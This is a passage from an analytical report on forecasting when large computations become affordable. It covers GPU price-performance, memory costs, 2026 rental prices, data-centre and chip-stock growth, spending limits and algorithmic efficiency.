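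| Epoch AI, chips sold | 2023–2025 | Bit-operations, weighted by spending | 49% | 1.7 |
| Epoch AI, chips sold, GB300 at 8 bits | 2023–2025 | As above, recalculated | 40% | 2.1 |

All these series use peak speeds from specification sheets. If a job reaches a smaller share of peak speed on newer chips than on older ones, its price-performance improves more slowly than any rate in the table.

### Memory gets cheaper much more slowly

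Memory is one reason a job may fall further below peak speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the amount of memory on Nvidia's chips and its bandwidth (the rate at which data moves between the memory and the processor) both grew 23% a year. Per dollar, memory capacity grew only 9% a year and bandwidth 8%, so they doubled every eight and nine years respectively. For the top chip of each year, both grew less than 6% a year per dollar. Since 2016 Nvidia has used high-bandwidth memory in its main AI chips, which is faster than the usual graphics memory but raises the price of the chip.

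As a result, the number of 16-bit operations a chip could do for each byte it fetched grew 32% a year. Multiplying large matrices uses each fetched number many times, so it can use the extra operations for a while. Most of the growth in processor speed is wasted on a job that uses each number only once.

The growth rate strongly affects when a computation becomes affordable. A tenfold gain takes less than seven years at 41% a year, but 27 years at 9%. A forecaster should therefore work out how many chips a computation needs for speed and how many it needs for memory, and project the two costs separately. If memory is the tighter limit at the end of the forecast, the date from the speed trend is too early.

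### Why a small buyer may not get the average rate

Google and Amazon design some of their own chips, which Epoch AI values at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners. By that measure, Google's TPU v6e delivered 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at the end of 2025, while a GB300 delivered 2.3 times as much. The 2.5-fold gap between the TPU v6e and the GB300 equals more than two years of progress at 49% a year. Outsiders could rent the TPU v6e, but the price would include Google's margin.

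Nvidia's customers pay a large margin as well. IBTimes UK's *'Freefall': Ken Griffin's GPU Warning Gets Blunt Backing From Michael Burry* gives Nvidia's gross margin as 75% of revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026. At that margin, a customer pays four times what the goods cost Nvidia. This company-wide figure is only a rough guide to the margin on any one chip.

A constant margin raises the price of computation without changing how fast price-performance grows. If it doubles the price, it delays affordability by one doubling time. A rising margin also slows that growth. Nvidia's margin was 64.9% in its 2022 financial year, when customers paid about 2.8 times the cost of the goods. The rise since then has set price-performance back by about ten months, at a growth rate of 49% a year.

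Renters also pay the cloud company's margin, and rental prices vary the most. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) found H100s renting for as little as $1.38 an hour on small clouds and marketplaces, and for up to $12.29 an hour on demand from the largest cloud companies. That ninefold difference is larger than five years of improvement in price-performance. Part of it reflects differences in service, and few large customers pay the top price. When S&P Global Energy announced daily price assessments for rented GPUs in late 2026, it named the chip's generation, the provider, the type of service and the contract as reasons prices are hard to compare.

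### What happened to prices in 2026

H100 rents fell through most of 2025 and then rose. Crosley (2025), in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*, cites an index that fell from $3.06 an hour in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025. SemiAnalysis's index of one-year contracts, which are usually cheaper than renting on demand, rose from a low of $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reports that the price on the trading platform Ornn rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to early September. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave two prices for the same week, $2.74 in an index of transactions and a median of $3.53 among 36 advertised prices.

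Advertised prices can also be misleading about when market prices change. SemiAnalysis explains that clouds tend to keep an on-demand price fixed until their chips are almost fully booked or stand idle, so the published price stays flat for months and then jumps. For example, Asianet Newsable reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October. To get a steadier figure, SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* combines prices from large clouds, smaller ones and marketplaces with surveys of contract prices, and weights them so that the index doesn't jump when the mix of sources changes.

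Rents for newer chips rose faster. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports increases since January of 35% for the H100, 120% for the Blackwell-generation B200 and 160% for the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory. This removed most of the advantage of renting a newer chip. In early September the B200 cost $6.75 an hour on Ornn, about 2.1 times as much as an H100, and it is about 2.3 times as fast with 16-bit numbers. Renters who switched from an H100 to a B200 got only about 11% more computation per dollar, whereas by Epoch AI's figures buyers got 76% more from a GB200 than from an H100.

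Memory prices rose the most. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices in the first quarter of 2026 were heading for about four times their level of a year earlier for LPDDR5 and about five times for DDR5, two common kinds of memory. According to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*, the research firm TrendForce expects supplies to stay tight through 2027 because manufacturers are prioritizing memory for AI systems and servers.

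Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, also rose in price. The New Indian Express reports that it sold for about $8,565 at launch in March 2025, $13,250 early in 2026 and $16,000 by August. If price-performance had grown at Epoch AI's 45% a year, before adjusting for inflation, the same performance should have cost about $5,000 by August 2026. At $16,000, the card's price-performance was about three years behind that trend.

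### How prices can rise while capacity grows

Rents rose in a year when the industry was adding chips at a record pace. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate that the world's chip capacity for serving tokens (the pieces of text that AI models process) was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. Epoch AI describes the article behind these numbers as informal and the comparison as difficult. But demand could have grown much less than tenfold and still outpaced supply, which is enough to raise prices.

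Small buyers felt the shortage most because they rent what is left over. Suppose clouds have 100,000 chips and AI companies hold long contracts for 80,000. A year later there are 350,000 chips, but AI companies have contracts for 335,000. Total capacity has grown 3.5-fold, while the number left for everyone else has fallen from 20,000 to 15,000. Something like this seems to have happened in early 2026. SemiAnalysis describes AI developers signing four- and five-year deals for tens of thousands of chips at a time, and renewing leases on old H100s instead of returning the chips to the market.

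The memory shortage made things worse. According to SemiAnalysis, server makers raised their prices by more than the added cost of memory, and some cloud operators then delayed or dropped new clusters because they no longer looked profitable. Even operators with money and chips faced other limits. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026) lists electricity, the power grid and chip factories, and the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, quoted by IBTimes UK, blames electricity for the rise in H100 rental prices. In July the Los Angeles Times' *With token prices collapsing and regulation rising, AI’s pricing power looks fragile* (2026) reported that the best GPUs and high-bandwidth memory were sold out for the rest of the year.

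SemiAnalysis expected rents to keep rising because, it argued, AI tools earn their users five to ten times what they cost. It has an interest in the market, since it helps clients find chips to rent. The investor Ken Griffin takes the opposite view. According to IBTimes UK, he compares the AI boom with the telecommunications boom around 2000, when companies laid more cable than customers needed and prices collapsed. Running an installed chip for another hour costs little, so in a glut its owner will accept almost any rent that covers the electricity.

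By the end of 2026 there were signs that GPU rental prices were starting to fall. Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that SpaceX cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from $15 or slightly more an hour to between $10 and $12, closer to what its largest customers paid. If the cut closed that gap, small customers had been paying between a quarter and a half more than large ones. World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* reports in early December that some AI companies were reselling capacity they didn't need and that prices for multi-year leases had fallen sharply. The main rental indices had barely moved, though, and Ornn's price for an H200 had risen from $4.56 in early September to $6.53 in Sen's report.

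For a forecast over decades, the shortage matters less than these swings suggest, because it changes the starting price and may not affect the long-run growth rate. If price-performance doubles every two years, starting from an H100-hour at $3.28 instead of $1.70 makes the affordable date 1.9 years later. That delay disappears if rents later return to trend.

### Choosing a rate for a forecast

The growth rate and the starting price should both fit the buyer.

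| Buyer | Series for the growth rate | Doubling time (years) | Starting price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that makes its own chips or buys the newest in bulk | Epoch AI, chips sold | 1.7 (1.4–2.3) | Production cost or negotiated price |
| Firm that buys Nvidia servers | Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit | 2.0 (1.7–2.5) | Quote for a complete server |
| Laboratory that rents | Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit | 2.0 (1.7–2.5) | Average contract or transaction price over two years |
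| Person who buys a card | Epoch AI, all GPUs | 2.5 (2–3) | Current shop price |
| Anyone whose job is limited by memory | Del Sozzo and colleagues, memory per dollar | 8–9 | Price per gigabyte, or per unit of bandwidth |

The ranges for the firm and the laboratory are judgments that span the main series. The laboratory averages its starting price over two years so that a single shortage or glut doesn't determine it.

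For forecasts that reach more than about ten years ahead, a doubling time of 2.5 years is a safer central estimate, with a range of 2 to 3. Much of the recent growth came from Tensor Cores and shorter number formats, and without such gains the doubling time would be about three years. The laboratory that was short by a factor of 100,000 needs 16.6 doublings. That would take 29 years at 49% annual growth, 33 years at a doubling time of 2 years, 42 at 2.5 and 50 at 3.

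Several signs suggest that a forecaster has chosen the wrong series. One is mismatched units, such as combining a growth rate that includes 4-bit speeds with a starting speed at 16 bits, or a rate in constant dollars with a budget that doesn't rise with inflation. Another is a series that includes chips the buyer can't get, or can't get at the price the series uses. A third is a rate measured over too short a period. For the same chip, the fall in rents that Crosley cites implies that price-performance grew 41% a year, while SemiAnalysis' contract index for the five months to March 2026 implies that it fell at an annual rate of more than 50%.

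The best way to check a growth rate is to apply it to what the buyer paid a few years ago and compare the result with today's price. An H100-hour cost about $3.06 in September 2024. If price-performance had improved by 45% a year, before adjusting for inflation, the same computation would have cost about $1.46 two years later. But the transaction index was $2.74 in October 2026, and a B200 was no cheaper for the same amount of work. The renter was therefore about 1.7 years behind the trend, although the two prices come from different indices. A temporary shortage can cause a gap that large, but if the gap persists after the next generation of chips reaches the rental market, the assumed growth rate was too high for that buyer.

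## Estimating how fast total computing power grows

The first-possible date depends on the leading organisation's spending as well as on price-performance. A forecaster can estimate both factors at once by measuring the growth of the largest machines, the largest training runs or the world's stock of chips. All three are called "available compute", but their growth rates range from 1.45-fold to 4.2-fold a year. A thousandfold increase takes almost 19 years at the lowest rate and less than five at the highest.

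### Scientific machines and AI supercomputers

The longest record is the TOP500, a list that has ranked scientific supercomputers since 1993 by how fast they solve linear equations with 64-bit numbers. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the speed of the top-ranked machine grew by a factor of 1.45 a year from 1994 to 2023.

The TOP500 list is a poor guide to AI computing power. Owners submit their machines voluntarily, cloud companies have little reason to do so, and Chinese owners stopped submitting theirs in 2022. The list's speed test also uses higher precision than AI needs. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku reach similar speeds on it, 5.6 × 10¹⁷ and 4.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but Eagle is almost seven times as fast as Fugaku with 8-bit numbers because Fugaku has no GPUs.

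*Trends in AI Supercomputers* therefore uses its own dataset, compiled from company announcements, news reports and existing lists. The dataset covers about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. Each sits on one campus, uses AI chips and had at least 1% of the leading system's performance when it opened. The paper fits growth trends to the 57 systems that ranked in the world's top ten when they started running.

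| | Summit, June 2019 | Colossus, March 2025 | Yearly growth among top-ten systems (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at 16 bits (FLOP/s) | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 2.5-fold (2.4–2.7) |
| AI chips | 28,000 | 200,000 | 1.6-fold (1.5–1.8) |
| Hardware cost (2025 dollars) | $200 million | $7 billion | 1.9-fold (1.8–2.1) |
| Power | 13 MW | 300 MW | 2.0-fold (1.6–2.2) |

The speed of the leading systems doubled every nine months. The number of chips and the performance per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year. Performance per chip grew faster than the 1.38-fold yearly trend for AI chips in general, probably because the leading systems used the best chips of each generation. Power use grew more slowly than speed because computation per watt rose 1.34-fold a year.

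Colossus was 57 times as fast as Summit, so the two record-holders alone imply slower growth, of about twofold a year. Summit, a US government machine, was unusually large for its time, and several other big systems from 2017 and 2018 also lie above the later trend. The 2.5-fold rate therefore describes how fast the performance of typical leading systems grew, while the record grew more slowly until companies overtook the scientific laboratories.

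The computing power of companies' largest systems grew 2.7-fold a year, while that of the largest government and university systems grew 1.9-fold. In March 2025, the largest public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 22% of the speed of Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. El Capitan cost about $600 million, less than a tenth as much as Colossus.

The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It includes about half of Meta's and none of Apple's, so disclosing just one of the largest missing machines could shift the trend.

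### The largest data centres in 2026

If these trends had continued, the leading system in June 2026 would have had the computing power of 500,000 H100s and drawn 600 MW. The actual leading systems were larger. Epoch AI estimated in June that the record for computing capacity at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, rising from 80,000 H100-equivalents to 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus in late May. It later estimated Colossus 2 at 1.5 million.

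Electrical power has grown more slowly than computing power. In September Epoch AI found that the record for the electrical capacity of a site's computing hardware had doubled every ten months, from 237 MW in August 2024 to 946 MW at Colossus 2. That is 2.3-fold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold for computing power, which doubles every seven months. The ratio of the two implies that computation per watt grows 43% a year. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports a similar improvement for AI hardware, roughly 40% a year.

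The site with the most power doesn't have the most computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana first in November, at 1,037 MW, ahead of Colossus 2 at 946 MW. But Colossus 2 has about 1,600 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 760 at New Carlisle in March. The power ranking is also uncertain, because about one in five of Epoch AI's power estimates is likely to be wrong by more than a factor of 1.4.

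Companies' building plans imply slower growth from here. On Epoch AI's June schedule, the record was due to rise from 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028, when Meta's Hyperion would take the lead, which is a doubling every ten months. The largest planned site by power is Microsoft's in Wisconsin, with 2,263 MW in May 2028. Reaching that from 1,037 MW means doubling only about every 17 months. Growth to these levels could come earlier or later than planned. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so a project that nobody has announced yet could hold the record in 2028.

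### The world's chips and the largest training run

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, three times as many as a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Because buyers need time to install the chips, the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was running by then if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

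The same figures imply that manufacturers sold about 4 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that quarterly sales had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 they grew roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips, which had not yet contributed to reported sales.

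The estimated growth rate depends heavily on the starting year. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's total computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes the whole surge. Its estimate for Nvidia's chips alone, starting in 2019, was 2.3-fold a year. Over ten years, growth of 3.3-fold a year produces 16 times as much computing power as growth of 2.5-fold a year. A long forecast shouldn't treat a one-time surge as if it happened every few years.

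The compute used in the largest training runs has grown fastest, by a factor of 4.2 a year between 2018 and 2024. *Power & grid demand*, a website that republishes Epoch AI's data, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The true record may be higher, since developers have disclosed little about their closed models since early 2025.

| Measure | Recent level | Growth per year | Doubling time |
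|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest TOP500 machine, 64-bit | El Capitan (4.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s at 16 bits) | 1.45-fold | 22 months |
| Top-ten AI supercomputers, 16-bit | 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, March 2025 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Largest data centre, computing capacity | 1.5 million H100-equivalents, 2026 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Largest data centre, power | 1,037 MW, November 2026 | 2.3-fold | 10 months |
| Largest known training run | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4.2-fold | 6 months |
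| World's stock of AI chips | 20 million H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 3-fold in 2025 | 8 months |
| AI chips sold per quarter | 4 million H100-equivalents, late 2025 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |

### Why the rates are not interchangeable

The computation used in training runs has grown faster than the computing power of the machines because runs have also become longer. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that the performance of leading company systems, each measured at its fastest AI precision, grew 3.0-fold a year. Training runs lengthened 1.4-fold a year, which implies that computation per run grew 4.2-fold a year (3.0 × 1.4). Epoch AI expects runs to reach their longest sensible length around May 2027. After that, computation per run can grow only as fast as the machines' computing power, unless developers combine several sites.

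The largest training run is also much smaller than the largest possible one. From 2019 to 2025, the leading company systems consistently had about ten times the speed that the largest known training runs needed. At 2.5-fold growth a year, a tenfold increase takes two and a half years. Estimates based on past training runs can therefore put the first possible date that much later than estimates based on the same companies' machines. The later date is better for predicting when someone will do the computation than for estimating when someone first could.

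The stock of chips accumulates from sales, so the two can grow at different rates. If the stock tripled to 20 million H100-equivalents in 2025, manufacturers sold about 13 million that year. Suppose sales then grow 2.5-fold each year. Manufacturers add 33 million in 2026 and 83 million in 2027, so the stock grows 2.7-fold to 53 million and then 2.6-fold to 137 million. The stock's growth rate gradually approaches that of sales, but it responds late to any change, so a forecaster who watches only the stock will notice a slowdown in sales growth a year or two after it begins.

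Even a count of operations per second doesn't measure capacity well for every job. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. The second figure comes from an index that also counts memory and the connections between chips, because running a large model depends heavily on both. The capacity to run brain emulations could also grow at a different rate if they move a lot of data for each operation, but nobody publishes a figure for it.

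### How much of the growth is spending

Since computing power is spending times price-performance, dividing the growth in computing power by the growth in spending leaves the growth in price-performance. In the 2019–2025 data, speed grew 2.5-fold a year and hardware cost 1.9-fold, which leaves 2.5 / 1.9 = 1.32. To find each factor's share, take logarithms, so that the two contributions add:

**share due to spending = log s / log (s · g)**

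For the leading supercomputers, that is log 1.9 / log 2.5, or 70%.

| Series | Computing power per year | Spending per year | Price-performance per year | Share due to spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ten AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 2.5-fold | 1.9-fold | 1.32-fold | 70% |
| Largest data centre, since 2024 | 3.3-fold | 2.3-fold (from power) | 1.43-fold | 70% |
| AI chips sold, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 1.7-fold (from capital spending) | 1.47-fold | 58% |

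The second row relies on the assumption that the cost of a site rises in line with its power, which is a reasonable approximation because the two grew at nearly the same rate in the earlier data. The third row uses the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, which Epoch AI estimates has grown about 70% a year since 2023. The result, 1.47-fold growth a year, is close to Epoch AI's separate estimate that price-performance grows 45% a year before adjusting for inflation. Some of that agreement may be luck, because the five companies also spend on buildings and warehouses, and other companies buy AI chips.

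Spending explains even more of the 2023 surge, about 90% by the formula above. In Epoch AI's January 2026 sales tables, Nvidia and Google's quarterly chip production rose 4.6-fold between the first and last quarters of 2023, from 117,000 to 534,000 H100-equivalents. The value of those chips at the tables' average prices rose 3.9-fold, from $3.2 billion to $12.6 billion. The number of chips rose only 2.7-fold, so part of the extra money went on faster, more expensive chips.

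### Who can use the total

At 40% utilisation, all 20 million H100-equivalents together would repeat the Grok 4 training run in about 18 hours, but nobody can use them all on one problem. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and Meta about a tenth. Neither company gives its AI laboratory all of its share. Google says about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, and Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show people.

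OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing power. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 10–15% of those in operation, and Anthropic probably had access to more than a million. Together with xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta, they probably used less than half of the world's total. Epoch AI calls these estimates tentative, particularly for Google and Meta.

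Even OpenAI can't devote all the computing power it rents to one computation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that in 2025 the company split its computing power roughly evenly between research and serving its users. The research half, 850,000 H100-equivalents, could have repeated Grok 4's training in about 17 days. That half is a better starting point for estimating a first-possible date than the world's stock, which is more than 20 times as large. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, starting from the world's stock would make the date about three and a half years too early.

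Renting also means that the owner of the largest machine isn't necessarily its largest user. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. A well-funded organisation without a data centre can therefore be the first to carry out a computation, if an owner is willing to rent to it. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

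The leading laboratories hold a larger share of the world's AI computing power each year. OpenAI went from about 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025, growing roughly fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the stock and keep growing fourfold a year while the stock triples, their share will double in about two and a half years and would pass 100% after about five years and seven months. So a forecaster can't extend OpenAI's growth rate past about 2031 without assuming that the world's chip production also speeds up.

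### How long spending can outgrow price-performance

The five large cloud companies have paid for most of their data centres with the cash their businesses generate. That cash is growing about 23% a year, while their capital spending is growing about 70%. On Epoch AI's trend lines, their combined capital spending overtakes this cash around the third quarter of 2026, though the date shifts by about three months depending on the starting point and how seasonal swings are treated. Oracle's capital spending already exceeds the cash it generates, and the trends put the same point in early 2027 for Alphabet and late 2028 for Microsoft.

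Once capital spending exceeds cash flow, the companies have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout from cash flow alone* reports that Alphabet has already raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon has sold bonds. According to The Next Web (2026), the cash Amazon had left after capital spending fell to $1.2 billion for the year to March 2026, from about $26 billion a year earlier. Investors meanwhile raised their forecast of the industry's 2026 AI spending from $485 billion to about $730 billion.

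If spending and cash flow were both $730 billion at the crossing and kept to their trends, two years later the companies would be spending about $2.1 trillion a year against a cash flow of $1.1 trillion. They would have to raise the other $1 trillion in that year alone. Lenders have some reason to fund them, since they are still profitable under accounting rules that spread the cost of a data centre over its working life. But the trend would require much more outside money than anyone has raised so far.

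Epoch AI nevertheless argued in August 2026, based on a study of Anthropic's expansion, that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and by the third quarter the company was spending nearly $10 billion on computing, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its computing spending has been growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. As long as AI companies can pay such large rents for computing, cloud companies can borrow against the contracts.

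The size of the economy sets a later and firmer limit on spending. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts the world's AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Growing 70% a year, it would reach 10% of today's world output in a little over four years. Unless AI itself makes the economy grow much faster, spending will have to slow by the early 2030s, whatever investors think of AI companies.

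#### Electricity and construction

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* predicts that power will limit growth before money or chips do. If the trends it reports continue, the leading system in 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. The largest site that Epoch AI tracks will have a quarter of that power in 2028. Companies can get around the limit by spreading a computation across several sites, as Google and OpenAI reportedly did for Gemini 1.0 and GPT-4.5. This works less well for a brain emulation if distant parts of the simulated brain have to exchange signals constantly.

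For the industry as a whole, growth depends on how quickly companies can build. At the start of 2026, the world's AI chips alone could draw over 10 GW, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Epoch AI multiplies this by 2.5 to include servers, cooling and everything else, which gives a total of at least 25 GW. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency 1.4-fold, the electricity supply has to grow 1.8-fold a year, so the industry needs to add about 20 GW in the first year and 35 GW in the second.

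BloombergNEF's *AI data center build advances at full speed* counts 15.9 GW of data centres under construction in the United States, 3.2 GW in Asia and the Pacific, and 2.9 GW in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Even if all 22 GW were for AI, they would cover only about a year of growth. Companies would soon have to start building much more to stay on the trend.

They have proposed much more. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) reports that the power demand of giant data centres announced in 2025 was twice that of the year before. Uptime Institute expects developers to build half of the proposed sites above 100 MW, and half of those to reach their planned capacity, so only 25% of the planned power would ever be used. This calculation leaves out the power used by sites that open below their planned capacity, so the true share may be higher. Even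 so, a forecaster who adds up announcements will greatly overestimate future capacity.

#### Chip production

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* cites an earlier projection that the number of AI chips produced will grow between 1.3-fold and 2-fold a year until 2030. If each chip also becomes 1.38 times as fast every year, new computing power will grow between 1.8-fold and 2.8-fold a year. The current rate of 2.5-fold is in the upper part of that range, so maintaining it would require chip production to grow at close to the highest projected rate.

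So far they have kept up. Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second, and their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. One quarter is weak evidence, especially when a customer is switching to a new chip model, but it shows no sign that growth is reaching a limit.

#### The case for a slowdown

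*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* gives a reason to expect a slowdown even if spending doesn't collapse. OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their computing power faster than the industry has, partly by taking over a larger share of its chips. Once they use most of those chips, they could keep growing fourfold a year only if the whole industry more than doubled its capital spending annually, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Otherwise they would have to slow to the industry's pace. Shortages of cash and electricity would also limit the industry's growth.

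This seems convincing for the 2030s but much less so for 2027. Construction already under way supports growth in the largest sites until 2028, though more slowly than in the past two years, and sales of new chips have not clearly slowed since 2024. A reasonable forecast might use 2.5-fold growth until about 2028, then assume that spending stops growing at some point between 2028 and 2033. That range is a judgment, and a financial crisis could stop the growth sooner.

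### When spending stops growing

If the leader's spending levels off, its computing power grows only as fast as price-performance. With price-performance doubling every two years, growth drops from 2.5-fold a year to 1.41-fold. At 2.5-fold growth, a computation that needs a thousand times the leader's current computing power becomes possible after seven and a half years. If spending stops growing after three years, the leader has 15.6 times today's computing power by then and still needs another factor of 64. That takes six doublings, or 12 years, so the computation becomes possible in year 15 instead of year 7.5.

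Growth in the world's stock slows more gradually, because each year's purchases still add to chips bought when budgets were smaller. If sales had been growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock would grow 1.8-fold in the first year of flat spending and about 1.6-fold in each of the next two, assuming nobody retires old chips. Growth would then approach 1.41-fold a year. Someone looking only at the stock could think for several years that total computing power was still growing much faster than price-performance, even though the largest buyer's budget had stopped growing.

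Small buyers fall further behind while the leader's spending grows 1.9-fold a year. If one computation first becomes possible a year later than another, its affordability lag is 1.9 years longer. Once spending levels off, the lag stays constant. If the leader's largest machine costs $50 billion at that point, a laboratory with $1 million is 15.6 price halvings, or 31 years, behind. It stays 31 years behind for every larger computation that the leader carries out on the same budget.

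## Allowing for methods that need fewer operations

The laboratory that stays 31 years behind the leader is waiting to carry out the same number of operations as the leader. AI developers usually need only to match an earlier model's performance, and better methods do that with fewer operations, so the requirement C falls while they wait. Pilz and colleagues give an example from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Training a program to classify them with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Price-performance growth of 49% a year would explain only a fivefold fall over those four years.

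### A third growth rate

Suppose better methods divide the requirement by a factor a each year. A buyer with budget B can then afford the performance in the year when

B · p(t) = C / aᵗ

With constant growth rates, the two dates become

first-possible date = log(K / S₀) / log(s · g · a)

**affordable date = log(K / B) / log(g · a)**

In the $100 billion example, if the number of operations required falls threefold each year, the laboratory's wait drops from 28.9 years to 7.7 and the leader's from 2.2 years to 1.1, so the affordability lag shrinks from 26.7 years to 6.6. Unlike growth in the leader's spending, better methods help everyone who can use them, and they save the most time for the buyer who would otherwise wait longest.

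A buyer who needs particular operations carried out has to set *a* to 1. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier work showing that the rate also varies widely outside AI. Between about 2001 and 2020, better algorithms made programs for linear programming, a common kind of optimisation problem, nine times as fast, or only 12% a year. A survey of more than 100 families of algorithms found that 30–43% had improved faster than hardware on moderately large problems, while many had hardly improved at all. A forecaster therefore can't assume a brain emulation will benefit as much as a language model.

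### Why large spenders keep a lead

In Pilz and colleagues' model, algorithmic efficiency is a second step after hardware price-performance. It turns the b operations that an investment i buys into performance p:

b = f_h(i), p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time. This produces an access effect, which lets more actors reach a given level of performance, and a performance effect, which lets each actor reach a higher level for the same money.

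Suppose a leader spends $100 million on each training run, a smaller company $1 million and an individual $10,000. If a dollar buys 1.49 times as many operations each year, and methods need a third as many operations for the same result, the effective computing a dollar buys grows 4.47-fold a year. The smaller company can match the leader's first model after 3.1 years and the individual after 6.2. But by the time the company catches up, the leader's $100 million buys a hundred times as much effective computing as it did at the start. Pilz and colleagues conclude that the largest spenders will usually be the first to discover new capabilities, even while older ones spread.

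Real leaders have other advantages. Some design their own chips, and leaders increasingly keep their methods secret. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. For a small buyer, the value of *a* should therefore reflect only methods that have leaked or that others have published or rediscovered.

Others can catch up with the leader if performance has a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further improvement has had little practical value. Once the leader reaches such a ceiling, it gains nothing more from the performance effect, while the access effect continues to lower the cost for everyone else. In the example above, the company would reach the ceiling 3.1 years after the leader, and the individual 6.2 years after. Diminishing returns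 also narrow the gap, though less completely. Even after others catch up, the leader may keep its customers because switching is inconvenient. In a contest such as automated trading, a tiny advantage can remain valuable.

This model assumes that everyone trains their own AI. A developer can instead release a trained AI's parameters, as Meta did with Llama 2 in 2023, and others can then use it without paying for the training run. The date when training becomes affordable therefore matters only to buyers who need an AI of their own.

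### GPT-2 in 2019 and 2026

Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2 shows how much of a falling price comes from hardware. In the post that Willison quotes, Karpathy says that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 Google TPU v3 chips for 168 hours at $8 an hour each, for a total of $43,008. His own run on eight H100s cost about $73, so the price fell roughly 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

| | GPT-2, 2019 | Karpathy's model, January 2026 | Change |
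|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $43,008 | $73 | 590-fold fall |
| Peak operations per dollar | 1.9 × 10¹⁷ | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 6.3-fold rise |
| Peak operations used | 8.1 × 10²¹ | 8.7 × 10¹⁹ | 94-fold fall |

"Peak operations" are the operations the chips would have done if they had run at full speed throughout. Multiplying 6.3 by 94 gives the whole 590-fold fall. On a logarithmic scale, the 94-fold reduction in the number of operations accounts for 71% of that fall.

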